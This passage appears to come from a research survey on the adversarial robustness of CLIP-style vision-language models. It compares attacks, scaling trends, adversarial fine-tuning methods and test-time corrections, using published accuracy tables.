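Experiments on several CLIP-like models agree with the theory. When Chowers and colleagues added random noise to the text embeddings, the models' answers became more consistent as the gap shrank, and clean accuracy stayed the same. Rounding the embeddings to a limited set of values gave a similar result. Closing the gap also improved accuracy on visual questions with reworded answers, even though rewording shifts the embeddings in a correlated way that the theorem doesn't cover.

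None of these tests changed any pixels, but the proof that labels stay the same implies that the method would not stop a pixel attack. The embedding of an attacked image is another value of u in the equation above, so an exact right-angle shift leaves the order of the prompts unchanged. A perturbation that makes CLIP misclassify the image before the shift therefore does so afterwards too. Noise in the prompts tilts the boundary between the classes, which matters more for images further away, whereas a pixel attack moves the image across the boundary without moving the boundary itself.

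This argument applies only to closing the gap after training. A model trained from the start to have no gap could end up with a different image encoder and different slopes.

Freiberger and colleagues weakened their attack by narrowing the gap between image and text embeddings, but they measured success by whether their picture outscored genuine photographs on the same prompt. Zero-shot classification instead compares prompts for one image, which cancels the shared offset. Comparing images does not cancel it, so their result may not carry over.

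*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) attributes CLIP's weakness to misalignment between images and texts, and reports that attacks scatter the image embeddings away from the text embeddings. Its method projects attacked embeddings onto a subspace derived from texts, then matches images and texts as distributions. The average improvement under PGD is 6.7% on ImageNet and its variants. But projecting onto a subspace that contains all the class prompts can't change a label, because it multiplies the image's cosine similarity with every prompt by the same number. The improvement must come from leaving out some text directions or from the matching step, so it isn't evidence that distance from the text region causes the errors.

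### Supervised classifiers collapse too

Ordinary classifiers trained on labels fail in much the same way as CLIP, although they have no captions, prompts or modality gap. This is the main objection to any explanation specific to CLIP. Gupta and colleagues compared pretrained ImageNet models under 40 steps of PGD. The budget in the fourth column is a quarter of one 8-bit step.

| Image encoder | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.25/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
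|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 76.71% | 28.22% | 0.65% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR, contrastive | 68.95% | 10.89% | 0.24% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL, no mismatched pairs | 74.56% | 32.61% | 1.89% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 81.07% | 59.57% | 27.53% |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3, contrastive | 76.66% | 39.89% | 2.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO, no mismatched pairs | 77.99% | 57.95% | 14.14% |

The supervised ResNet-50 loses almost all its accuracy at 1/255, so neither contrastive training nor a modality gap is necessary for a collapse. Under both supervised and contrastive training, small changes add up and the model uses faint predictive patterns, so these two mechanisms are better candidates for the common cause.

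Contrastive training may still make models less robust. Both contrastive models in the table do worse than the supervised model with the same architecture, at both budgets. For ResNet-50, the difference is 17 points at 0.25/255 and almost disappears at 1/255, where both models are close to zero. For ViT-B/16, it grows from 20 points to 25. But these are off-the-shelf models, and their training may differ in other ways that affect robustness.

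The CIFAR experiments control for more of the differences between models. Gupta and colleagues trained every model with the same architecture for 1,000 epochs, used nearly the same image alterations, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy loss | 18.6% | 13.6% |
| Labels, contrastive loss | 24.3% | 11.9% |
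| No labels, contrastive loss (SimCLR) | 13.7% | 8.7% |

With labels, the contrastive loss does better than cross-entropy on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. Contrastive training without labels does worst on both. The form of the loss therefore seems to matter less than which pairs it treats as mismatched. SimCLR treats images of two different dogs as a mismatched pair and pushes them apart, which spreads each class out and brings its images closer to the boundaries. When Gupta and colleagues detected and removed many of these false mismatches during training, CIFAR-10 accuracy under the same attack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%.

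CLIP's training probably has a milder form of this problem. A batch of 32,768 pairs will often contain many photographs of dogs, and the loss pushes each photograph away from the captions of all the others. But two captions that both mention a dog have similar embeddings, which limits how far apart the photographs' embeddings can end up.

SimCLR learns from images alone, so these experiments can't show how much captions or the modality gap contribute. Testing this for CLIP would require training the same image encoder on the same pictures, with the same crops and number of steps, once on labels and once on captions. A third model could use captions that contain only the class name, such as "a photo of a dog", and treat pictures of the same class as matches. It would have a text encoder and could develop a modality gap, but its captions would carry no more information than the labels.

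If all three models failed at the same budgets, captions and the gap would add little to the general weakness of image classifiers. If only the model trained on full captions failed at smaller budgets, the more likely cause would be the captions or the false mismatches they create. If both caption models failed at smaller budgets than the one trained on labels, the more likely cause would be the text encoder, the contrastive loss or the gap. All three models might already have close to zero accuracy at 1/255, so the test would need budgets well below that, or a measurement of the smallest perturbation that changes each predicted label.

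## Whether larger models, more data or adversarial training help

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on 400 million image-caption pairs, and other groups have since trained larger versions on billions. Scale makes CLIP more accurate on ordinary pictures, but so far there is little sign that it makes the model harder to attack. OpenAI's larger models fail under gradient-based attack as completely as its smaller ones. Training on attacked images does help, though it somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images. Scale may matter more once the training data includes attacked images.

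### Scale helps with new image sources

Larger CLIP models handle natural changes in image source better. The table shows two of OpenAI's undefended models on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch, with and without an attack at 2/255. The ViT-B/32 figures come from *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026), and the ViT-L/14 figures come from Schlarmann and colleagues.

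| Model | Renditions, clean | Renditions, attacked | Sketches, clean | Sketches, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.26% | 0.45% | 40.75% | 0.17% |
| ViT-L/14 | 87.9% | 0.0% | 59.6% | 0.1% |

The larger model is about 20 points better on both test sets, but the attack eliminates this advantage. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a ViT-L/14 with 336 by 336 pixel input. That model scores between 61% and 89% on five test sets with new kinds of pictures, and 0% on all five under attack at 4/255.

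All of these attacked scores are at or near zero, so ranking undefended models by size would need budgets well below one 8-bit step.

The undefended models attacked in these three papers all use OpenAI's weights, so the largest is ViT-L/14 and none was trained on more than 400 million pairs. Wang, Xie and colleagues also list a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size, but report only its clean accuracy. The three papers therefore don't show how well an undefended ViT-H/14 (the next size up), a CLIP model trained on billions of pairs, or SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model trained on about 22 billion images, would withstand white-box attack.

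### A scaling trend for a different kind of attack

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, cover a much wider range. They tested 36 image classifiers, including 12 CLIP models and four SigLIP models, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their measure is the attack success rate, counted only over images that the model initially got right. Fitting it to data and to model size separately gave

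success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16·log₁₀(training images)

success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39·log₁₀(parameters)

The success rate falls by about 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

The two causes overlap, because developers usually train larger models on more data. In this sample, the correlation between data and size is 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of data almost vanished:

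success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46·log₁₀(training images) − 12.53·log₁₀(parameters)

According to the data-only formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the success rate by 13.5 points. In the joint formula, with model size held fixed, the reduction is only 2 points. Most of the apparent benefit of more data therefore probably comes from the larger models that tend to be trained on it, but the size of each effect is uncertain because model size and data are correlated and there are only 36 models.

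Most CLIP models are less robust than expected for the size of their training set, especially the small ViT-B/32. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of captions and images collected from the web is the reason. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against DINOv2-G, a large model trained without labels or captions on 142 million selected images. The largest SigLIP models came close to this rate but did not match it, despite training on about 155 times as many images. Within a single CLIP architecture, though, more data nearly always helped.

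Model size is also hard to compare between CLIP and other classifiers. The study lists about 150 million parameters for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 88 million for a supervised ViT-B/16. The difference is mostly CLIP's text encoder, which does not process the image. On the fitted trend, those extra parameters alone should lower the success rate by 3 points.

A more basic problem is what the study counts as an attack. The six categories are:

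- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks laid over the picture
- added objects from another dataset
- standard image corruptions
- artistic renditions from ImageNet-R.

These changes are not limited to small pixel differences, and they are made without using the weights of the model under test. Zimmerli and colleagues call them black-box attacks, but they have more in common with image corruption and new image sources than with PGD. The size formula predicts a success rate of about 26% for a model as large as OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but Schlarmann and colleagues' APGD attacks at 2/255 fooled that model almost every time. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so their good results for SigLIP 2 are little evidence of how it would fare against one.

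### Two ways to train on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues' work on small image classifiers made adversarial training a standard defence. At each step, the trainer attacks the current model, then updates the model's weights to do better on the attacked images. Adversarial fine-tuning applies this method to a pretrained CLIP image encoder.

Mao and colleagues' version is called TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder φ on labelled ImageNet pictures. For images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the objective is

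TeCoA: min over φ of Σᵢ max [ −log p_yᵢ(z) ], with ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximization is an ordinary untargeted attack on cross-entropy, and the outer minimization trains the encoder to withstand it. The probabilities cover only ImageNet's 1,000 class prompts. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that this distorts the embedding for classes outside ImageNet, because the loss has no term that preserves the similarities between images and those classes' prompts.

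Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor prompts. With φ₀ for the original encoder, which stays fixed, the objective is

FARE: min over φ of Σᵢ max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖², with ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is close to the label-free attack, with the distance measured from the original model's clean embedding. The clean image is a permitted choice of z, so a low loss also keeps clean embeddings near their old positions. In the earlier example of a dog photograph, the embedding had to move by at least 4.7% of its length before the label could change to "cat". If the new encoder keeps the embedding of every permitted version of that photograph within that distance of the original embedding, no attack within the budget can change the label. Training can't guarantee this, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum.

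Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 with both methods for two passes over ImageNet, using ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation OpenAI used to train the original model. They then ran the same two APGD attacks that had reduced the original model's accuracy to zero. The last three columns show averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet, clean | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
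|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The encoders trained at a budget of 2/255 keep 43.6% and 43.1% accuracy under attacks of that size on datasets not used in their training. No undefended CLIP model tested at this budget has reached similar accuracy through larger size or more data.

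### What the protection costs

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by 13.1 points for TeCoA and 6.1 for FARE. Some loss is expected if Ilyas and colleagues are right that faint, easily disturbed patterns help to classify clean images, since a robust encoder cannot rely on them.

Robustness can't account for all of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses on other datasets. Its clean accuracy rises by 5 points on ImageNet but falls from 77.9% to 50.1% on Stanford Cars. Fine-tuning on labels seems to have made the encoder better at ImageNet's classes and worse at others. FARE, which was fine-tuned on the same images without labels, scores 70.5% on Stanford Cars. Fine-tuning a control encoder on clean, labeled ImageNet images would show how much of TeCoA's drop comes from training on ImageNet's labels.

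Whether the added robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share q of images carries a perturbation of 2/255 and the rest are clean. On the 13 datasets, the original encoder has an overall accuracy of 73.1(1 − q), and the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 has 67.0(1 − q) + 43.1q. FARE is therefore more accurate overall when q is above about 12%. For TeCoA the threshold is 23%. Someone who cares more about attacked images than clean ones, such as the operator of a content filter, would accept the loss of clean accuracy even if attacks were much rarer.

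On PCAM, the task of spotting tumour tissue, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% at both attack budgets. It probably gives the same answer for nearly every image, attacked or not, which would explain why the attacks don't lower its accuracy. Without PCAM, FARE's small average lead over TeCoA at 4/255 disappears, with both at about 31%.

Robustness learned from ImageNet photographs evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of picture. Without an attack, the original CLIP scores 62.6% on EuroSAT's satellite photographs, while both encoders trained at 2/255 score about 26%. Under attack at 2/255, those two encoders score 12.8% (TeCoA) and 6.2% (FARE), where guessing would give about 10%.

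Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget reduces clean accuracy more. In Dong and colleagues' tests of ViT-B/32, a TeCoA encoder trained at 1/255 averaged 52.62% accuracy on clean images and 8.38% under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. Training at 4/255 instead raised accuracy under the same attack by about 6 points, to 14.80%, but lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points, to 37.67%.

### Fine-tuning methods from 2026

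More recent methods try to reduce this cost, mostly by preserving more of what the original encoder knew. Three from 2026 take different approaches.

Dong and colleagues train encoders against attacks built at several levels of a class tree, so a perturbation of a fox picture might also be designed to stop the encoder from recognising a canine or a carnivore. They found that encoders trained only on the specific classes were weaker at classifying images into the broader groups. Their strongest version averages 45.39% accuracy over 15 datasets under 20 steps of PGD at 1/255. Its clean accuracy is 62.49%, compared with 64.90% for the undefended model.

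*AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) keeps TeCoA's cross-entropy loss but changes the target. TeCoA trains the encoder to put all the probability on the correct label, while AGFT trains it to match the original model's probabilities for the clean image, softened by a higher temperature. If the original model gave a picture of a wolf some probability of being a husky, the new encoder learns to keep that relationship when the picture is attacked. On the same 15 datasets, AGFT's accuracy is 46.57% under the same kind of attack and 61.35% on clean images.

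Cui, Guan and Zhang start from the fact that only movement of the image embedding along the difference between two prompt embeddings changes which prompt scores higher. FARE penalises movement equally in all directions, including those that don't affect the classification. Matching the original model's probabilities instead penalises movement along the difference between prompts i and j, near the original embedding, in proportion to pᵢpⱼ, the product of their probabilities. This targets the directions that matter for the training prompts, but the penalty for a pair of classes is close to zero if either has a probability near zero, and it doesn't account for classes outside the training list.

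Their method, TRAG, tries to predict which directions will matter for new classes. It calculates how the embedding of each text in a known set would move if its input word vectors changed slightly. It then penalises movements of the image embedding more heavily along those directions, giving the most weight to texts that the original model scores as relevant to the image. The penalty is ΔrᵀMΔr, where Δr is the movement of the normalised image embedding away from its original clean position and the matrix M weights each direction. For a normalised version of FARE, M would be the identity matrix.

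The table gives their averages over 16 datasets, with each encoder trained and tested at the same budget. The undefended ViT-B/32 scores 65.6% on clean images.

| Method | 1/255, clean → attacked | 2/255, clean → attacked | 4/255, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3% → 38.4% | 49.2% → 26.3% | 37.5% → 14.0% |
| FARE | 61.9% → 38.7% | 57.1% → 29.3% | 47.7% → 17.9% |
| AGFT | 60.9% → 43.2% | 56.4% → 33.6% | 49.0% → 21.4% |
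| TRAG | 63.7% → 44.4% | 59.6% → 35.1% | 54.6% → 22.2% |

At 1/255, TRAG lowers average clean accuracy by only about 2 points. This slightly understates the loss on other datasets, because the average includes ImageNet, the training dataset. At 2/255, TRAG raises clean ImageNet accuracy from 61.9% to 71.2%. Average clean accuracy falls by 7 points on the other 15 datasets, or by 6 points when ImageNet is included.

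Small differences between methods from different papers mean little. For FARE on ViT-B/32 at a training budget of 4/255, Dong and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 37.95%, while Cui, Guan and Zhang report 47.74%. The two papers average over sets of datasets that are not identical, but at 1/255 their averages differ by only 2 points, so the choice of datasets is unlikely to explain a gap of 10. Differences in how each group trained FARE probably matter more. AGFT's lead of 1.2 points over Dong and colleagues' strongest version is well within that variation.

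### Size after adversarial fine-tuning

Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger encoder, ViT-L, with five methods. These are the results for three of them under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over the same 15 datasets:

| Method | ViT-B, clean → attacked | ViT-L, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.62% → 37.62% | 66.39% → 38.43% |
| FARE | 59.67% → 37.18% | 67.71% → 39.62% |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 62.14% → 42.72% | 68.38% → 44.25% |

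Across all five methods, the larger encoder gains 6 to 14 points on clean images but only 0.8 to 2.4 points under AutoAttack. It gains 1.9 to 5.3 points under 20 steps of PGD, so part of the benefit disappears when the attack gets stronger.

By Zimmerli and colleagues' measure, the larger encoder, ViT-L, would count as less robust than ViT-B. Dividing the averages gives a rough attack success rate for TeCoA of 28% on ViT-B and 42% on ViT-L, and the rate is also higher on ViT-L for the other four methods. ViT-L has about three and a half times as many parameters, so the size trend predicts a fall of about 7 points. One possible reason for the rise is that ViT-L correctly labels many harder images by a small margin, and these are the easiest to attack. ViT-L isn't necessarily weaker on the images that both encoders label correctly.

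A comparison between papers suggests a much larger benefit from size. Cui, Guan and Zhang tested ViT-B/32 encoders and Schlarmann and colleagues tested larger ViT-L/14 encoders on 12 of the same datasets, besides ImageNet. At 2/255, average robust accuracy on those 12 datasets is 27% for the smaller TeCoA encoder and 44% for the larger one, and 30% and 43% for FARE. Size isn't the only difference, because the groups trained and tested their encoders separately and the larger encoders use 14-pixel patches instead of 32-pixel ones.

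Still, the comparison suggests that larger encoders may help more than the small gains in Dong and colleagues' table indicate. Their ViT-L TeCoA encoder scores 38.43% at 1/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues' scores 43.6% at 2/255, even though the larger perturbation budget should lower its score. The datasets overlap only partly, but Dong and colleagues' larger encoders may be less robust than adversarial fine-tuning can make encoders of that size.

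Zimmerli and colleagues cite two studies of adversarial training in which larger size also helped ordinary classifiers. On ImageNet, larger models were generally more robust under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, robustness grew with both model size and the amount of synthetic training data, but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

### Attacked images from the start

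Wang, Xie and colleagues put attacked images into CLIP's main training instead of adding them afterwards. Their model, ΔCLIP, is a ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion image-caption pairs from the web. It uses CLIP's usual contrastive loss, but an attacker first changes the images to make them match the wrong captions:

min over φ of max L(x + δ, captions), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

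They also added a captioning loss and trained on an equal mix of original and synthetic captions. The text encoder was pretrained on clean data and kept frozen.

Adversarial training often needs five to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues. They kept the cost down by doing most of the work on small images with short attacks:

| Stage | Image width | PGD steps | Budget | Images seen |
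|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The whole ΔCLIP training run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. It processed more than 2,000 times as many images as FARE's two passes over ImageNet, which cover about 2.6 million.

They tested the model with the same two APGD attacks as Schlarmann and colleagues, at 4/255. The last two columns give averages over nine datasets other than ImageNet and its variants.

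| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Nine others, clean | Nine others, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA ViT-L/14, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE ViT-L/14, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

ΔCLIP retains four fifths of its clean accuracy on ImageNet under a perturbation budget that reduces the original CLIP's accuracy to zero. On the nine other datasets, its robust accuracy is more than twice that of either fine-tuned encoder, and its clean accuracy matches that of OpenAI's undefended model.

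ΔCLIP is larger than the OpenAI model and was trained on more data with better captions, so comparing the two doesn't show that ΔCLIP became robust without losing accuracy on clean images. An ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same pairs would probably be more accurate on those images, and the difference between it and ΔCLIP would be the accuracy lost to robustness.

ΔCLIP's results also vary widely across datasets. On EuroSAT, it scores 37.8% without an attack and 5.0% with one, again worse than guessing. The same attack lowers its accuracy by 27 points on CIFAR-10, but only from 91.7% to 88.0% on Stanford Cars, where the FARE encoder scores 12.7% under attack. A loss of under 4 points is surprisingly small for a dataset with many similar car models, so it is worth checking with the other two attacks in AutoAttack.

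Wang, Xie and colleagues think that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes TeCoA and FARE overfit to it, and that ΔCLIP does better because its training data is varied. The results fit this explanation, since ΔCLIP leads TeCoA by 17.5 points on ImageNet, which TeCoA trained on, and by 33 points on the nine other datasets. If the larger encoder were the main cause, there would be less reason to expect such a gap between the two leads. But the comparison changes the model size, image size, data, number of attacked images and training budget all at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

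An experiment could separate the effect of model size from the effect of data by training ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 on attacked images from both ImageNet and DataComp-1B, with the same number of steps and the same budget. Adding a clean run for each would measure how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The DataComp runs would need a lot of compute, though Wang, Xie and colleagues' first stage suggests that much of the comparison could use images only 112 pixels wide.

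## Whether the true class can be recovered from an attacked image

Unlike adversarial fine-tuning, which changes the encoder's weights, test-time corrections change the attacked image or its embedding just before classification, with little or no change to the weights. They depend on the model being able to recover the true class after an attack has fooled it. A person can do this easily, and still sees a dog in an attacked photograph of one. It is harder to establish whether CLIP can recover that class without being given the label, and whether it still can when the attacker knows about the correction.

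### Attacking the image a second time

Xing and colleagues use the label-free attack as a defence. Their test-time counterattack (TTC) takes an incoming image x, attacked or not, and proceeds as follows:

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 per pixel value and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length, τ = ‖φ(x+n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
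3. Otherwise, run a few PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from φ(x), within a budget of 4/255.
4. Average the starting noise and the perturbation after each step, with more weight on later steps, then add the average to x and classify the result.

The counterattack doesn't require the true label or the class prompts. If its budget is at least as large as the attacker's, it could produce the original clean image. But its objective doesn't favour that image, and Su and Balogh point out that moving an image away from the wrong answer doesn't necessarily move it towards the right one.

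The table shows results for ViT-B/32 under ten steps of PGD. The counterattack takes two steps at 1/255 and five at 4/255.

| Images | Attack budget | Attacked, without → with TTC | Clean, without → with TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 datasets | 1/255 | 2.70% → 39.17% | 61.51% → 59.75% |
| Average of 16 datasets | 4/255 | 0.09% → 20.63% | 61.51% → 55.99% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 1.15% → 38.41% | 59.69% → 49.39% |
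| ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.00% → 12.68% | 59.69% → 34.00% |

Random noise of the same size, without the PGD steps, reaches only 3.86% on average at 1/255, so the gain comes from the direction of the counterattack. On ImageNet, TTC with the 4/255 settings improves overall accuracy only if more than two thirds of the incoming images are attacked. The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing the size of the attack.

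The attacker in these tests had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could account for the counterattack by approximating it with a single step, but they report no results. Su and Balogh ran such a test at 4/255 on six datasets. When the attack maximised the classification loss after the counterattack, average accuracy with TTC fell from 16.46% to 1.28%, which removed almost all of TTC's gain. A weaker defence may explain part of the fall, because they list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for this test, half the usual one.

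### Why small noise barely moves an attacked image

Step 2 depends on an observation that Xing and colleagues call "false stability". Random noise of 1/255 or 4/255 moves an attacked image's embedding less than a clean image's. With larger noise, the attacked image's embedding starts to move disproportionately far.

They explain this with a linear estimate, in which small noise n moves the embedding by about J·n, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. PGD has already followed the directions in which the loss rises fastest. They argue that random noise has little effect at the point where the attack ended because only a tiny component of it lies along those directions. A clean image has not been pushed along any such direction, so noise moves its embedding more.

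The measurement is more convincing than the explanation, because random noise also has only a tiny component along any single direction at a clean image. The noise's average squared effect on the embedding is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of J, and nothing in the explanation implies that this sum is smaller after an attack.

### ATAC and the label the attacker leaves behind

ATAC (augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction), Su and Balogh's own method, corrects the embedding instead of the pixels. It embeds the image along with five altered views: a mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. These changes disrupt a perturbation more than they disrupt the picture, so the views' embeddings should lie partway back towards the true class.

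For an attacked image, the shifts from the original embedding to the five views tend to point the same way, whereas for a clean image they scatter. If their average cosine similarity to the mean shift exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the embedding by seven times the mean shift. (The printed formulas have the shift the other way round, which would move the embedding away from the views and contradict the description.)

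On ViT-B/32, under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, ATAC raises average accuracy on 13 datasets from 0.11% to 80.94%. Clean accuracy falls from 62.57% to 60.20%. CLIP with ATAC is therefore more accurate on attacked images than the original CLIP is on clean ones. On Food101, a set of food photographs, CLIP with ATAC reaches 96.11% on attacked images, while the original CLIP reaches 83.88% on clean ones.

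A correction that merely undid the attack could not do this. The factor of seven helps to show what happens. Suppose the attack leaves the dog photograph with a margin of −0.05 and the five views average −0.02. The corrected margin, before rescaling the embedding to length 1, is

−0.05 + 7 × 0.03 = 0.16

This is more than five times the clean photograph's margin of 0.03. Suppose instead that CLIP had misclassified the clean photograph, with a margin of −0.01, and the attack lowered the margin to −0.07. If the views average −0.05, the corrected margin is 0.07, and CLIP correctly classifies an image that it misclassified before the attack.

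The extra information comes from the attacker, as it did on PCAM. An untargeted attack moves the embedding away from the true class, so anyone who can estimate the direction of the attack can reverse it and read off the label. Su and Balogh tested this explanation by varying how much the attack reveals. These are averages over six datasets:

| Attack | CLIP alone | CLIP with ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
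| Untargeted PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| Untargeted PGD, stopped once the label is wrong | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| Label-free PGD | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| Targeted PGD | 0.21% | 35.44% |

The second row is the most informative because accuracy rises at a budget of 127.5/255, which is enough to turn any picture into uniform grey. If ATAC relied mainly on what was left of the photograph, a larger attack should make its task harder. The last two rows are better evidence that CLIP can recover something without relying on clues from the attack, because those attacks don't directly push away from the true label. Accuracy still recovers in those rows, but by less than half as much.

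None of these attackers knew about ATAC. Su and Balogh also designed two attacks that exploit knowledge of the defence, and ran them at 4/255 on six datasets, where accuracy under ordinary PGD was 76.67%. One attack scattered the shifts so that the correction wouldn't start, and accuracy fell to 24.25%. The other triggered the correction and maximised the loss of the corrected embedding, which reduced accuracy to 7.21%. Both attacks took only ten steps, so a longer search might reduce accuracy further. Few attackers would find the attack's running time, about 0.65 seconds per image, a serious obstacle, though Su and Balogh count it as an advantage of the defence.

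### CLIPure and the blank prompt

In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) also correct the embedding, but without altered views. Their simpler version, CLIPure-Cos, measures how normal an embedding is by its similarity to a prompt with no class name, "a photo of a." They found that clean and attacked images differ in this similarity, and the correction raises it in several small steps. A second version, CLIPure-Diff, measures normality with part of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2.

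The reported results on ImageNet at 4/255, under the two APGD attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues used, are among the highest for any defence of CLIP:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| CLIPure-Diff | 73.1% | 65.0% |
| CLIPure-Cos | 76.3% | 72.6% |

The paper's experiments section now begins with a note warning against taking these numbers at face value. According to the note, the attack did not properly compute gradients through the purification steps, so it was not a genuine adaptive attack and the results reflect hidden gradients.

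Geometry also suggests that CLIPure-Cos can't do what the table implies. Write u for the normalised image embedding and b for that of the blank prompt. Each step moves u within the plane that contains u and b. If the steps are small enough for the embedding to keep some of its original direction, the result is a·u + c·b with a and c positive, and the score of class k becomes

a·(u·t̂ₖ) + c·(b·t̂ₖ)

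The first term doesn't change the class ranking produced by the attack. The second term favours the same classes for every image, because b and the prompts are fixed. If it changes the label of an attacked dog photograph from "cat" back to "dog", it also favours "dog" on attacked photographs of cats. If the blank prompt is equally similar to both class prompts, the second term doesn't change which of the two classes ranks higher. Such a correction can hardly restore 72.6% accuracy across 1,000 classes by itself, so a failed attack is a more likely explanation.

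This argument doesn't cover CLIPure-Diff, or CLIPure-Cos with steps large enough to overshoot. CLIPure-Cos takes only 1.14 times as long to run as CLIP alone, so testing it properly should take little compute.

### A comparison from 2026

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several corrections on ViT-B/16 over 16 datasets. Its own method, BaP, borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden rule in a model so that a trigger produces a chosen response. In BaP, the defender plants the rule by slightly editing the weights of one layer. The trigger is the average shift that attacks cause in that layer, limited to directions in which clean images vary little.

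If an image produces a strong response, BaP corrects it in three steps. The first two push the embedding away from its current position, as TTC does. The third pulls the layer's activity back towards the range typical of clean images. Most of the improvement comes from the first two steps, without which BaP's average accuracy at 1/255 falls from 52.3% to 22.3%.

The table also includes R-TPT, which adjusts the prompts for each image using many altered views of it. The two columns at 4/255 are averages weighted by the number of datasets in each of the paper's four categories. "AutoAttack" here means only its targeted APGD part, run for 50 steps.

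| Correction | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 35.4% | 30.5% |
| BaP | 61.1% | 52.3% | 42.3% | 22.1% |

TTC does much worse here than in its original paper. The model accounts for part of the difference, but even on ViT-B/32 the same weighting gives TTC about 31% at 1/255, compared with the original 39%. TTC's gain almost disappears under the targeted attack at 4/255. BaP is several times faster than R-TPT and slightly ahead of it under PGD, but clearly behind it under AutoAttack.

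Wang and colleagues also tested BaP against an attacker who knows about the planted rule. On ImageNet at 1/255, the attack raised the classification loss while trying to keep the response below the detection threshold. Accuracy fell from 39.6% to 27.2%, a much smaller drop than for TTC or ATAC. But this attack targets only the detector. Its loss uses the model's prediction before the correction, so it doesn't search for images that stay misclassified after it. ATAC's accuracy was 24.25% under the corresponding evasion attack and 7.21% under an attack on the full correction. BaP's accuracy could also fall further if the attack targeted its full correction.

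### Detecting an attack is a separate task

A detector only has to decide whether someone has altered the image. It can succeed without identifying the true class, and the system can then reject the image or pass it to a person.

The CLIP-based detector by Krakover and colleagues, for example, only flags suspicious images. An attacker who knows about such a detector could add its score to the loss and try to keep that score low.

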